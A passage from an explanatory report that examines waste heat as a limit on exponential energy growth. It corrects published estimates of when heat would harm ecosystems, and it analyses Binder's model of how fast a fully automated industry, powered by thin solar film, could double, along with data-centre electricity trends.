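A dark film on bright sand would thus add more heat than the electricity it produced. It would reach the radiative-forcing boundary after covering 10 million square kilometres, about half of all deserts. This somewhat overestimates the heating, because many deserts are darker than bright sand and the atmosphere absorbs some of the light that sand reflects. On this estimate, though, heat could become a problem about one doubling before the film covered all deserts. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate change* explains that changes in reflectivity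 from land use already count towards radiative forcing.

Building on the forest site would add little heat by reducing reflection, because the forest is already dark, but it would harm living things far more than building in the desert. Clearing the trees would also release their carbon. Trees cool their surroundings by evaporating water, so the site would become hotter without them even if the planet absorbed little more sunlight. Choosing sites only to limit heat would favour dark, fertile land over bright deserts.

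Designers could reduce the heating in deserts by making the film reflect the infrared light it cannot turn into electricity, or by whitening some of the ground nearby. If white ground reflected 80 per cent of the light, a little over half a square metre of it would cancel the heat from each square metre of film. Dust would gradually darken the white ground, and whitening it would disturb more desert.

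Solar power on the ground, unlike fusion, can also add only a limited amount of heat. Clouds and air reflect most of the sunlight that Earth returns to space, while the land and sea return only about 24 watts per square metre. Making the surface completely black would therefore add about 12,000 TW of heat before feedbacks, which is still enough to cause a runaway greenhouse in some models.

### Estimates of when heat would become the limit

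Scientists have made versions of this argument since at least the 1960s. When the world had about 3 billion people, Time magazine reported the British physicist John Fremlin's calculation that body heat would eventually stop population growth. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote about the heat from industry in 1969.

The best-known early estimate is in the astronomer von Hoerner's *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975). He assumed that humanity could not warm Earth by more than about 1 °C without severe changes to sea level, clouds and rainfall. Using the fourth-power law of radiation, he calculated that this limit would allow energy use of 2,100 TW, 317 times the world's total at the time. At 7 per cent growth a year, energy use would reach that level in 82 years.

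This limit was too high because von Hoerner included the 30 per cent of sunlight that Earth reflects and left out feedbacks. At 0.76 °C per watt per square metre, 1 °C of warming corresponds to only about 670 TW. But he also greatly overestimated growth by using the rate for Western countries in the decades after the Second World War. At that rate, humanity would have been using about 270 TW by 2025 instead of 19 TW. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) repeated his calculations with newer data, after more than four decades of much slower growth.

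Balbi and Lingam estimate that if a civilisation's energy use grows by about 1 per cent a year, its planet will become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. For humanity, the growth started around 1800. Their thresholds include 6 °C of warming, for severe harm to living things, and 42 °C, for the eventual loss of liquid water.

Without feedbacks, 6 °C of warming takes about 10,000 TW of new heat and 42 °C takes about 71,000 TW. By the same formula, if humanity's energy use grows by 1 per cent a year from today's 19 TW, it would cause 6 °C of warming in about 630 years and 42 °C in about 820. Feedbacks would bring the 6 °C threshold forward by roughly 90 years.

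Balbi and Lingam find similar timescales for energy from a planet's star and for nuclear or fossil energy. Under exponential growth, even large differences in heat per terawatt have little effect on the timescale. At 1 per cent growth, a power source that added only a tenth as much heat would delay the same warming by 230 years, or just over three doublings. However, solar panels on the ground could not keep expanding for that long, because they would run out of land. To reach the highest temperatures, the civilisation would have to bring in more starlight from space or release energy from fuel.

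### Boiling oceans in 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) reach a much earlier date in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They calculate that waste heat would raise Earth's surface to 100 °C in 1,000 years at 1 per cent growth, but in only 67 years at 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of data centres.

The calculation applies the growth rate of data centres to all the energy people use. It starts from 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 TW, which includes the fuel used in every car, furnace and power station. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, only 1.5 exajoules. Their recent growth doesn't suggest that steelmaking or transport will also grow by 15 per cent a year.

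The time to boiling is ln(H/D) ÷ r, where H is the heat needed to bring the surface to 100 °C, D is present energy use and r is the growth rate. By Nachtrieb and Smith's method, H is about 13.7 million exajoules a year:

all human energy: ln(13.7 million ÷ 633) ÷ 0.15 = 67 years

data centres alone: ln(13.7 million ÷ 1.5) ÷ 0.15 = 107 years

Starting from a value more than 400 times smaller adds only 40 years, because energy use doubles every 4.6 years at this rate. Even with this correction, no planet could sustain 15 per cent growth for much more than a century.

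Another simplification makes the estimated date too late. Nachtrieb and Smith's result implies that Earth starts at 255 kelvins, the temperature it would have without a greenhouse effect, and their formula has no feedbacks. Under that formula, water boils at about 435,000 TW of added heat, whereas in the climate models that Abbot and Malani cite, a runaway greenhouse begins at 12,000 to 25,000 TW. If data centres' power use grew by 15 per cent a year, it would reach that range after 83 to 88 years, although the oceans would take longer to heat up.

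Ecosystems would fail long before the planet reached the boiling point of water. With climate feedbacks, about 4,000 TW of heat would eventually warm the planet by 6 °C, and the data centres would reach that level after 76 years. Warming of roughly 10 °C accompanied the extinction at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago, which destroyed more than 80 per cent of marine species.

Nachtrieb and Smith's formula implies that boiling Earth's surface would take more than three times the power Earth absorbs from sunlight, so most of that power would have to come from fusion or from space. They calculate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to fuel such growth. In their simulation, AI grows at 15 per cent and everything else at 2 per cent, solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and the deuterium lasts until 2200. The simulation leaves out climate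 change, but by their formula the surface would boil decades before the deuterium ran out.

Nachtrieb and Smith also list reasons why growth might slow, such as higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of text for training AI models. They present collecting solar power in space as the obvious next step if growth does not slow. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would have an interest in that conclusion, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

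### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give a still shorter time. They estimate that Earth takes up 4.76 × 10^23 joules for each degree of warming and that only 0.3 °C remains before warming reaches 1.5 °C. The planet is gaining 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, so:

(0.3 × 4.76 × 10^23) ÷ (2.19 × 10^22) = 6.5 years

They expect crossing this threshold to cause an irreversible collapse of ecosystems. They propose a tenth planetary boundary for AI's waste heat, which would compare the heat from computing with any heat AI saves elsewhere in the economy.

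The countdown extrapolates greenhouse warming and includes no contribution from future AI. Zhu and Zhu call the planet's yearly heat gain waste heat, but it comes mainly from gases that keep absorbed sunlight from escaping, as Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* explains. The gain is nearly 700 TW, while data centres used an average of about 0.05 TW in 2024. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's direct heat is currently minor.

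They nevertheless suggest that uncontrolled growth in AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. To cut it to five, AI would have to add an average of about 200 TW over those five years. This is more than ten times all the energy humanity uses and over 4,000 times what data centres used in 2024, so AI's waste heat could not shorten the countdown that much.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C by 2025 and was adding 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, warming will pass 1.5 °C around 2030, earlier than Zhu and Zhu calculate. The two dates are close partly by luck, because Zhu and Zhu overstate how much warming is left before 1.5 °C but assume a rate of 0.46 °C per decade, well above the measured one. Damage to coral reefs and other ecosystems rises as the planet warms, but no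 evidence shows that the whole biosphere would collapse at 1.5 °C.

A separate boundary for AI's heat would also make little physical sense, because a watt of heat from a data centre warms the planet as much as a watt from a steelworks. The existing boundary for radiative forcing could cover both.

### Whether output can grow without more heat

Economists reply that growth in output need not mean growth in energy use. Abbot and Malani, a climate scientist and an economist, begin with a simple identity. The growth of energy use equals the growth of population plus the growth of income per person, minus the growth of output per unit of energy. From 1965 to 2020 the yearly averages, in per cent, were:

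1.54 + 1.73 − 1.20 = 2.07

If output per unit of energy kept rising by 1.2 per cent a year, the economy could grow by 1.2 per cent a year without using more energy. If population also stayed constant and income kept growing at its past rate, energy use would grow by 0.53 per cent a year, and a runaway greenhouse would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, as the physicist Tom Murphy assumed in an earlier estimate, a runaway greenhouse would be about 300 years away.

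Abbot and Malani then model how inventions become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If the difficulty rises slightly more slowly than in their central case, the economy never reaches the heat limit, but if it rises at the median rate that earlier researchers measured across industries, the economy gets there in under 100 years. Because the model holds output growth fixed and energy accounts for only 2 per cent of the inputs to production, every 0.1 percentage points of lost productivity growth requires about 5 percentage points of extra growth in energy use. Real economies would probably grow more slowly instead, so the model's dates are a poor guide to when the limit would arrive, though the model does show that a distant heat limit depends on steady invention.

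Their identity gives a less reassuring result for a self-expanding machine economy. If its output doubled every year while its output per unit of energy rose by 1.2 per cent a year, it would need 98 per cent more power each year. To keep its power use constant, it would have to double its output per unit of energy every year.

That might be possible for a while in computing. According to Zhu and Zhu, the logic operations in today's chips typically release about 100,000 times more heat than the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information. Closing the whole gap would allow about 17 doublings of computing with no extra energy. The energy efficiency of computing has historically doubled about every two years, which would close the gap in a few decades, but an economy that doubled every year would need the gap to close in 17 years. Factories have far less room to improve. Making steel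 from ore, for example, already takes only two or three times the chemical minimum energy. An economy that mostly builds machines would therefore have much less scope than one that mostly sells software to grow without using more energy. Hein and Rudelle (2020) argue more generally, in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, that heat would cap the size of the world economy even after carbon emissions stopped.

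Curtis and Lugauer model what happens if warming from waste heat damages the economy. In their model, heat lowers output and slows technical progress, while investment in heat-saving technology reduces the heat released per unit of output. In the long run, output can grow only as fast as this technology improves. If it does not improve, the economy stagnates instead of collapsing.

Their dates are far too early to use as forecasts, and they warn against doing so. In their simulations, waste heat warms the planet by 1 to 2 °C by 2100. Waste heat is now 0.04 watts per square metre, and if it grew by 2 per cent a year, it would cause only about 0.13 °C of warming by 2100, even with feedbacks. Waste heat could still stop growth later, but this would protect the biosphere only if growth slowed before the warming severely harmed living things.

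### Heat that kills ecosystems but not machines

In Curtis and Lugauer's model, the share of output lost to warming is 1 − 1/(1 + 0.0045 × ΔT²), where ΔT is the warming in °C. At 6 °C the loss is 14 per cent. An economy that doubled every year would make that up in less than three months. Economists developed this formula for human economies, which depend on farms and outdoor workers, so a machine economy might lose less.

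Basic engineering also suggests that machines could tolerate a lot of warming. A reactor that produces heat at 600 kelvins can turn at most half of it into electricity when its surroundings are at 300 kelvins. If the surroundings warmed by 42 °C, the maximum would fall only to 43 per cent. Solar panels lose roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of their output per degree, so the same warming would cut their output by about 15 per cent. Storms and rising seas would cause further damage, but owners could move or strengthen their equipment, which forests and coral reefs cannot do.

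A runaway greenhouse would probably stop machines too, at least those built like today's. Triggering one would take 12,000 TW or more of new heat, over nine doublings from present energy use. Growth would reach the radiative-forcing boundary in fewer than five doublings and 6 °C of warming in fewer than eight. Between these levels and a runaway, a machine economy might keep growing while ecosystems failed. Heat would end growth in time to save the ecosystems only if the machines' owners depended on living things, cared about them or had to obey a limit.

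Local heat could do harm even earlier. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that heat from cities will warm whole continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C by 2100, although the global total of such heat is still tiny. If 510 TW of heat came from the 1 per cent of land that people have built on, those areas would release nearly 400 watts per square metre, twice the sunlight that reaches a sunny site. Winds would carry some of that heat into the surrounding countryside.

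The oceans would also delay the warning, because they take decades to centuries to warm fully. An economy that doubled every year would have released about 1.8 × 10^23 joules by the time it reached 4,000 TW. By Zhu and Zhu's figure for Earth's heat capacity, that would warm the planet by only about 0.4 °C. If the heat stayed in the top 70 metres of the ocean, the warming would be nearer 2 °C. In either case, most of the eventual 6 °C would still be to come, and two more doublings would take the economy past the level that triggers a runaway greenhouse in some models.

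## How fast an industry that builds itself could grow

How soon an industry could reach the limits of land and heat depends on how quickly its factories and power plants could build more of themselves. The most detailed estimate, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, is about one doubling a year, assuming full automation but no improvement in today's production methods. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most, but they seldom assume that machines will do all the work.

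### From a table of purchases to a growth rate

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to use such data to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

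An imaginary economy with only two industries shows the idea. One builds machines and the other supplies electricity. A machine in a factory builds two new machines a year. Building machines at a rate of one a year also uses one unit of electric power, and supplying that unit takes one machine in a power station. To build 100 machines a year, the economy therefore needs 50 machines in factories and 100 in power stations. If all the new machines join these 150, the growth rate is:

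100 ÷ 150 = 0.67 per year

New machines start work immediately, so growth compounds continuously. At a growth rate of 0.67 a year, the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.67 years, or just over a year. If people took half of the new machines for their own use, doubling would take 2.1 years. If the economy instead switched to solar equipment that needed two machines for each unit of power, it would need 250 machines to build 100 a year and would double in 1.7 years.

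The original economy grows fastest when two-thirds of its machines are in power stations. If it starts with nearly all of them in factories, it has too little electricity to run the factories and must build power stations first.

Binder's model applies the same reasoning to 398 industries:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the materials and services an industry uses up, D gives what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings it must hold. If every industry grows at the rate g, gBx is the new equipment and buildings they need. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which the industries' output exactly covers all these needs.

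Binder adds two industries to replace human workers, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. At the maximum growth rate, construction rises from 5 to about 20 per cent of the economy's output, and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent.

### Doubling times under different assumptions

Binder has published results from several versions of this model, and their growth rates are not interchangeable.

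| Version | Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Today's methods and working hours | 1.2 years |
| Part 1 | Factories run day and night | 0.9 years |
| Part 1 | Day and night, with costlier fuel and ore and with construction delays | 1.2 years |
| Part 1 | The same, with people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |
| Part 1 | Day and night, solar power with four-hour batteries at 2023 costs | 1.9 years |
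| Part 1 | The same at projected 2030 costs | 1.5 years |
| Part 3 | Redesigned and older production methods, day and night | 4 to 8 months |

In his August 2026 article, Binder puts the economy's doubling time at roughly a year, or nearer two years if it replaces fossil fuels at today's costs. He also gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests only half its output, but that figure excludes replacing fossil fuels. An economy that did both would probably take about three years to double. Even that estimate may be too short, because it assumes four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours was not nearly enough for a reliable solar supply, and Binder agreed.

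Tables for other rich countries give similar results. If labour were free, the doubling time would range from 1.0 years with France's production methods to 1.8 years with Germany's. This range excludes Ireland and Britain, whose figures Binder considers unreliable.

The cost of replacing workers affects growth more than the August article suggests. Binder writes there that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth much. But in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the doubling time lengthens from 1.2 years to 2.1 when robots are ten times as expensive and need ten times as much computing.

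Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds faster growth without assuming any new technology. Automated firms could do without offices and payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years has little extra value in an economy that doubles every year. If robot labour cost almost nothing, some firms could benefit from returning to the methods of 1947, which used more workers but less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder is unsure how large several of these gains would be, and his fastest results assume no delays for permits.

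### Why energy is the tightest constraint

In an economy that runs on solar power, electricity limits growth more than any other product. Binder calculated each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce as much output as the economy used, directly and indirectly, to build it. This version of the model leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, so its growth rates are higher than those in Part 1.

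| Industry | Payback time today (years) | Payback time with solar electricity (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Oil and gas | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An industry's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by its payback time. Solar electricity has a payback time of 1.57 years, which limits its growth rate to 0.64 per year, so its output takes at least 1.1 years to double. The whole economy takes about 1.4 years to double because it has to expand its other industries too. In the same model, an economy powered by fossil fuels doubles in seven months.

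Solar power slows growth because nearly all the energy a panel will ever need goes into making it, before it delivers any power. A gas power station, by contrast, takes little energy to build compared with what it produces, and it burns its fuel as it runs. In an economy that doubles every year, half of all panels are less than a year old, so many of them have not yet produced as much energy as it took to make them.

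### A power system that repays its energy in days

Ordinary solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, because manufacturers build them to survive for decades outdoors. Binder asked how light a solar power system could be if it only had to last one year. His thin plastic film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Making a square metre of film takes about 4.1 megajoules, which it generates in 1.2 days at an average output of 40 watts.

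A working system also needs cables, converters, power lines and storage for the night. The next table gives the energy needed to build a system that delivers steady power to factories 1,000 kilometres away.

| Part of the system | Energy to build (MJ per watt delivered) | Days to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
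| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The batteries turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, so the system needs more film, but the ore costs almost nothing. At this distance, the batteries save more energy than it takes to make them. Without them, the line would need about 2.5 times as much conducting metal, because it would have to carry the midday peak and would stand idle at night. The whole system would then take 12.3 days to generate as much energy as it took to build.

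Factories take energy to build as well. Over a working life of decades this adds little to the energy cost of each product, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have produced very little. Binder's aluminium smelter, for example, takes 2.6 million MJ to build. Its yearly output of aluminium represents 62 million MJ, so it has to run for 16 days to put as much energy into aluminium as went into the smelter. Adding up such effects for every step gives a total payback time of 10.4 + 154g days, where g is the growth rate per day. At the fastest possible growth, g multiplied by the payback time equals one:

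10.4g + 154g² = 1

This gives a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise the doubling time to 16 days. Binder's other designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, have doubling times between 9 and 23 days.

An economy that started from today's energy use and doubled every 16 days would cover all of Earth's land with film in less than five months. A real economy is likely to grow more slowly, because this calculation considers only the limit set by energy supply. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips could grow more slowly because they need longer supply chains. Parts of the design are unproven. The battery's catalyst has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, and the delivery vehicles would have to make up for the energy used to make them 19 times faster than American road haulage does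 now. But even a system that took ten times as long to double would need only 160 days, so energy payback need not prevent annual doubling if engineers can build something like this.

### Caesium, iodine, tin and copper

The film system needs a few scarce elements. In the next table, reserves are deposits that miners could work profitably today, and resources also include deposits they might work later. All amounts are in millions of tonnes.

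| Element | For 100 TW | For 1,000 TW | For 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | no estimate |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no estimate |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |

Reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at 60 to 70 TW, less than two doublings from today's energy use. Neither shortage would necessarily stop growth. Seawater contains vast amounts of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and engineers could probably design a similar film without caesium. Tin reserves would last until about 480 TW.

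Copper would be harder to find at the largest scale, 6,000 TW, which would need more than three times the known resources. Miners already work ore that is about 0.5 per cent copper, down from about 2 per cent in 1900. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of Earth's crust, could replace much of the copper. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

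The amounts in the table cover only the equipment in use at one time. That equipment would wear out after a year, so an economy that doubled every year and recycled nothing would have to mine twice those amounts in total. With a two-year doubling time, it would have to mine 3.4 times those amounts, because a larger share of its output would replace old equipment.

### Robots, rats and fruit flies

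In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought used a rougher method and estimated a similar starting speed. They expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output perhaps tenfold. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots, doubling their number in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. In the final stage, machines become microscopic and copy themselves much faster.

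The industry would probably run short of power in its first stage. Ten times as much output would need almost ten times as much energy unless efficiency improved greatly, and in Binder's model of the transition, electricity takes five to eight years to grow even eightfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason to expect a gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

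Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up once robots are building robots. In comparable industries, costs have usually halved after one to five doublings of production. If robots become twice as easy to make after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on. Energy use could then pass 510 TW in under four years and 6,000 TW in about five. But industries such as steelmaking, which have little room left to save energy, could not keep halving the energy they use per unit of output.

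Animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a ceiling of 100 trillion robots, each as energy-efficient as a human body, running on 5 per cent of Earth's sunlight. This is roughly right, since 5 per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts is 8,650 TW, enough for 87 trillion robots at 100 watts each. That much power is also more than Binder's film would produce if it covered all the land, so growth would have to stop well short of this ceiling to leave living things much room.

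### Whether the possible rate is a likely one

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy in which machines do every job and their owners reinvest nearly everything. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder accepts that full automation might not happen, in which case economists who predict slow growth would be right.

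Robots are improving but cannot yet do every job in a factory. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. A robot that succeeded at each step 96 per cent of the time would finish a 20-step job without a mistake in only 44 per cent of attempts, although it could often correct its mistakes. General-purpose language models are less reliable. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

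### Tasks that resist automation

Economists have mostly responded to the general idea of explosive growth rather than to Binder's tables. They mainly object that a few tasks machines cannot do could hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. In a simple case of their formula, an economy has two tasks and its output is 1 ÷ (1/a + 1/b), where a and b are how much of each task gets done. If both are 2, output is 1. If machines increase a without limit while b stays at 2, output still cannot rise above 2.

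The history of computers suggests that large gains in machine capability need not speed up economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

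If automation continues at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060. They warn that their numbers are preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year. The timing has also varied, so the argument for a delay is stronger than the argument for any particular date. Princeton's (2026) summary of a February talk about the work gave a delay of 75 years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites the paper as suggesting that an explosion might become detectable after 2100.

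Other economic models disagree about whether weak links would last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, and finds that human labour then remains necessary even with unlimited computing power. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually take over every task, even when tasks depend on one another, though the model sets no date for this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

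Much of this disagreement concerns gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces. Energy use depends more on physical output, which could grow much faster than GDP. For example, if people mainly wanted more nursing and teaching from other people, a thousandfold increase in solar panels might add little to GDP but would still cover a lot of land. The weak links that matter most for the biosphere are therefore those in mining, construction and manufacturing.

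Binder argues that those industries could grow a great deal even if people still had to do some of the work. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, provided they could learn it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is 4.3 doublings, which would raise energy use from 19 to about 380 TW if it rose in proportion to output. Needing people for one task in 20 might therefore stop industry's growth before it reached 510 TW, but needing them for only one in 100 would let it grow far beyond that.

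### Permits, construction and demand

Construction delays slow growth because equipment produces nothing until it is installed. In the two-industry economy, new machines started work at once and output doubled in just over a year. If every machine had to wait before starting work, the growth rate g would satisfy g = 0.67 × e^(−g × wait), with the wait in years. Output would double in about two years with a two-year wait, and in just over three years with a five-year wait.

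Five years is not an extreme assumption, since a new long-distance power line in the United States often takes ten years from proposal to operation, much of it spent on permits. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* says that Binder's result of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. The two-industry economy suggests this is too optimistic if regulation means long waits, though growth would still be many times faster than today's.

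But the formula assumes that officials approve twice as many projects each time the economy doubles. If they approved the same number of equally large projects every year, capacity would grow by a fixed amount annually, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Binder expects competition between countries to discourage such limits on approvals.

Weak demand could also slow growth. Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all the goods, especially if people lost their wages. Another replied that factories could buy from other factories, and that arms races can absorb any amount of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, a tenfold increase would take about 190 TW. Demand for higher living standards could therefore support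 several doublings, but growth to thousands of terawatts would probably require military rivalry, or owners or machines that pursued expansion for its own sake.

Advanced chips are another possible obstacle. A reader in the same discussion thinks chip production could limit growth after a few doublings, even with very high spending. Binder replies that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he has not studied the chip industry in detail.

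### The slow first doubling

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth, like the imaginary economy with too few power stations. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from the present American mix of industries to the fastest-growing mix, using 71 industries instead of 398. It assumes that full automation is available from the start and that people's consumption never falls below today's level.

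Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity takes the longest because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Its output doubles in 4.3 years at today's working hours, or 2.4 years if factories run day and night. With round-the-clock operation, half-year construction delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If the world's total energy use followed this path and every later doubling took 20 months, it would reach 510 TW about 11 years after full automation.

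The timing depends only weakly on how much investors put in at the start. In a simpler model, Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years if they put 13 per cent of GDP into the automated sector each year. Even at 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve years, because the automated sector reinvests everything it makes.

### Years to each threshold

The following table shows how long energy use would take to grow from about 20 TW to three thresholds. The first is 510 TW of new heat, at which industry would reach the planetary boundary for radiative forcing. The other two are the output of Binder's film, about 600 TW from a tenth of the land and 6,000 TW from all of it. The 2 per cent growth rate is close to the long-run growth of human energy use, and 15 per cent is the recent rate for data centres. The table assumes steady growth from the first year and leaves out the slow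 first doubling, so it is not a forecast.

| Threshold | Doublings from 20 TW | At 2% a year | At 15% a year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510 TW | 4.7 | 164 years | 23 years | 9.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 600 TW | 4.9 | 172 years | 24 years | 9.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 6,000 TW | 8.2 | 288 years | 41 years | 16.5 years | 8.2 years |

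## How fast computing's electricity use is growing

Data centres, which house the computers behind websites, stored files and AI, have recently increased their electricity use by about 15 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it every five years. Companies are spending heavily to speed up this growth, so data centres are a well-measured example of how fast one kind of machine industry can grow today, while people still do much of the work.

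### Data centres and AI in 2025

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that they used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024. Total electricity demand grew by only 3 per cent, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity.

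Much of this has nothing to do with AI. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use by 2030 and conventional ones to increase theirs by 40 per cent. The IEA expects the two together to reach 950 TWh. If x is the AI-focused use in 2025:

3x + 1.4(485 − x) = 950

This gives about 170 TWh for AI-focused centres, or 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and 315 TWh for the rest. The growth figures are rounded, so these estimates could be off by 10 or 15 TWh. AI-focused centres also do some other work, and conventional ones run some AI. Still, Nachtrieb and Smith clearly overstate AI's share for 2024 when they attribute the whole 1.5 per cent to it. AI-focused centres increased their use by 50 per cent in 2025, so in 2024 they used only about 0.4 per cent of the world's electricity.

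The next table compares these amounts with global NPP, taken as 125 TW, and gives the area of Binder's thin solar film needed to supply them at 40 watts per square metre.

| Electricity use | TWh a year | Average power (GW) | Power compared with NPP | Film needed (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 170 | 19 | 0.02% | 490 |
| All data centres, 2024 | 415 | 47 | 0.04% | 1,200 |
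| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 55 | 0.04% | 1,400 |
| All data centres, 2030, IEA projection | 950 | 108 | 0.09% | 2,700 |
| All data centres, 2035, top of IEA range | 1,700 | 194 | 0.16% | 4,900 |

Generating even the largest amount of electricity would need less than a fifth of the area of Sicily, but about 20,000 square kilometres with solar parks like today's. Computing is far from taking a noticeable share of the energy or land that living things use.

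Computing's growing electricity use matters more in some countries. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated in 2024 that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, up from 58 TWh in 2014. It projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. The upper figure looks hard to reach. It would require about 400 TWh of growth in five years, and the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that total American electricity use will grow by little more than that between 2025 and 2030.

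### Projections for 2030 and 2035

The IEA's projections for 2030 have changed little. In 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh. The April 2026 figure was 950, and the *World Energy Outlook* in November raised it to roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). All three imply growth of 14 to 16 per cent a year. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because they come from one agency using similar methods. But the agency bases its near-term figures partly on expected shipments of AI servers, which manufacturers plan well ahead.

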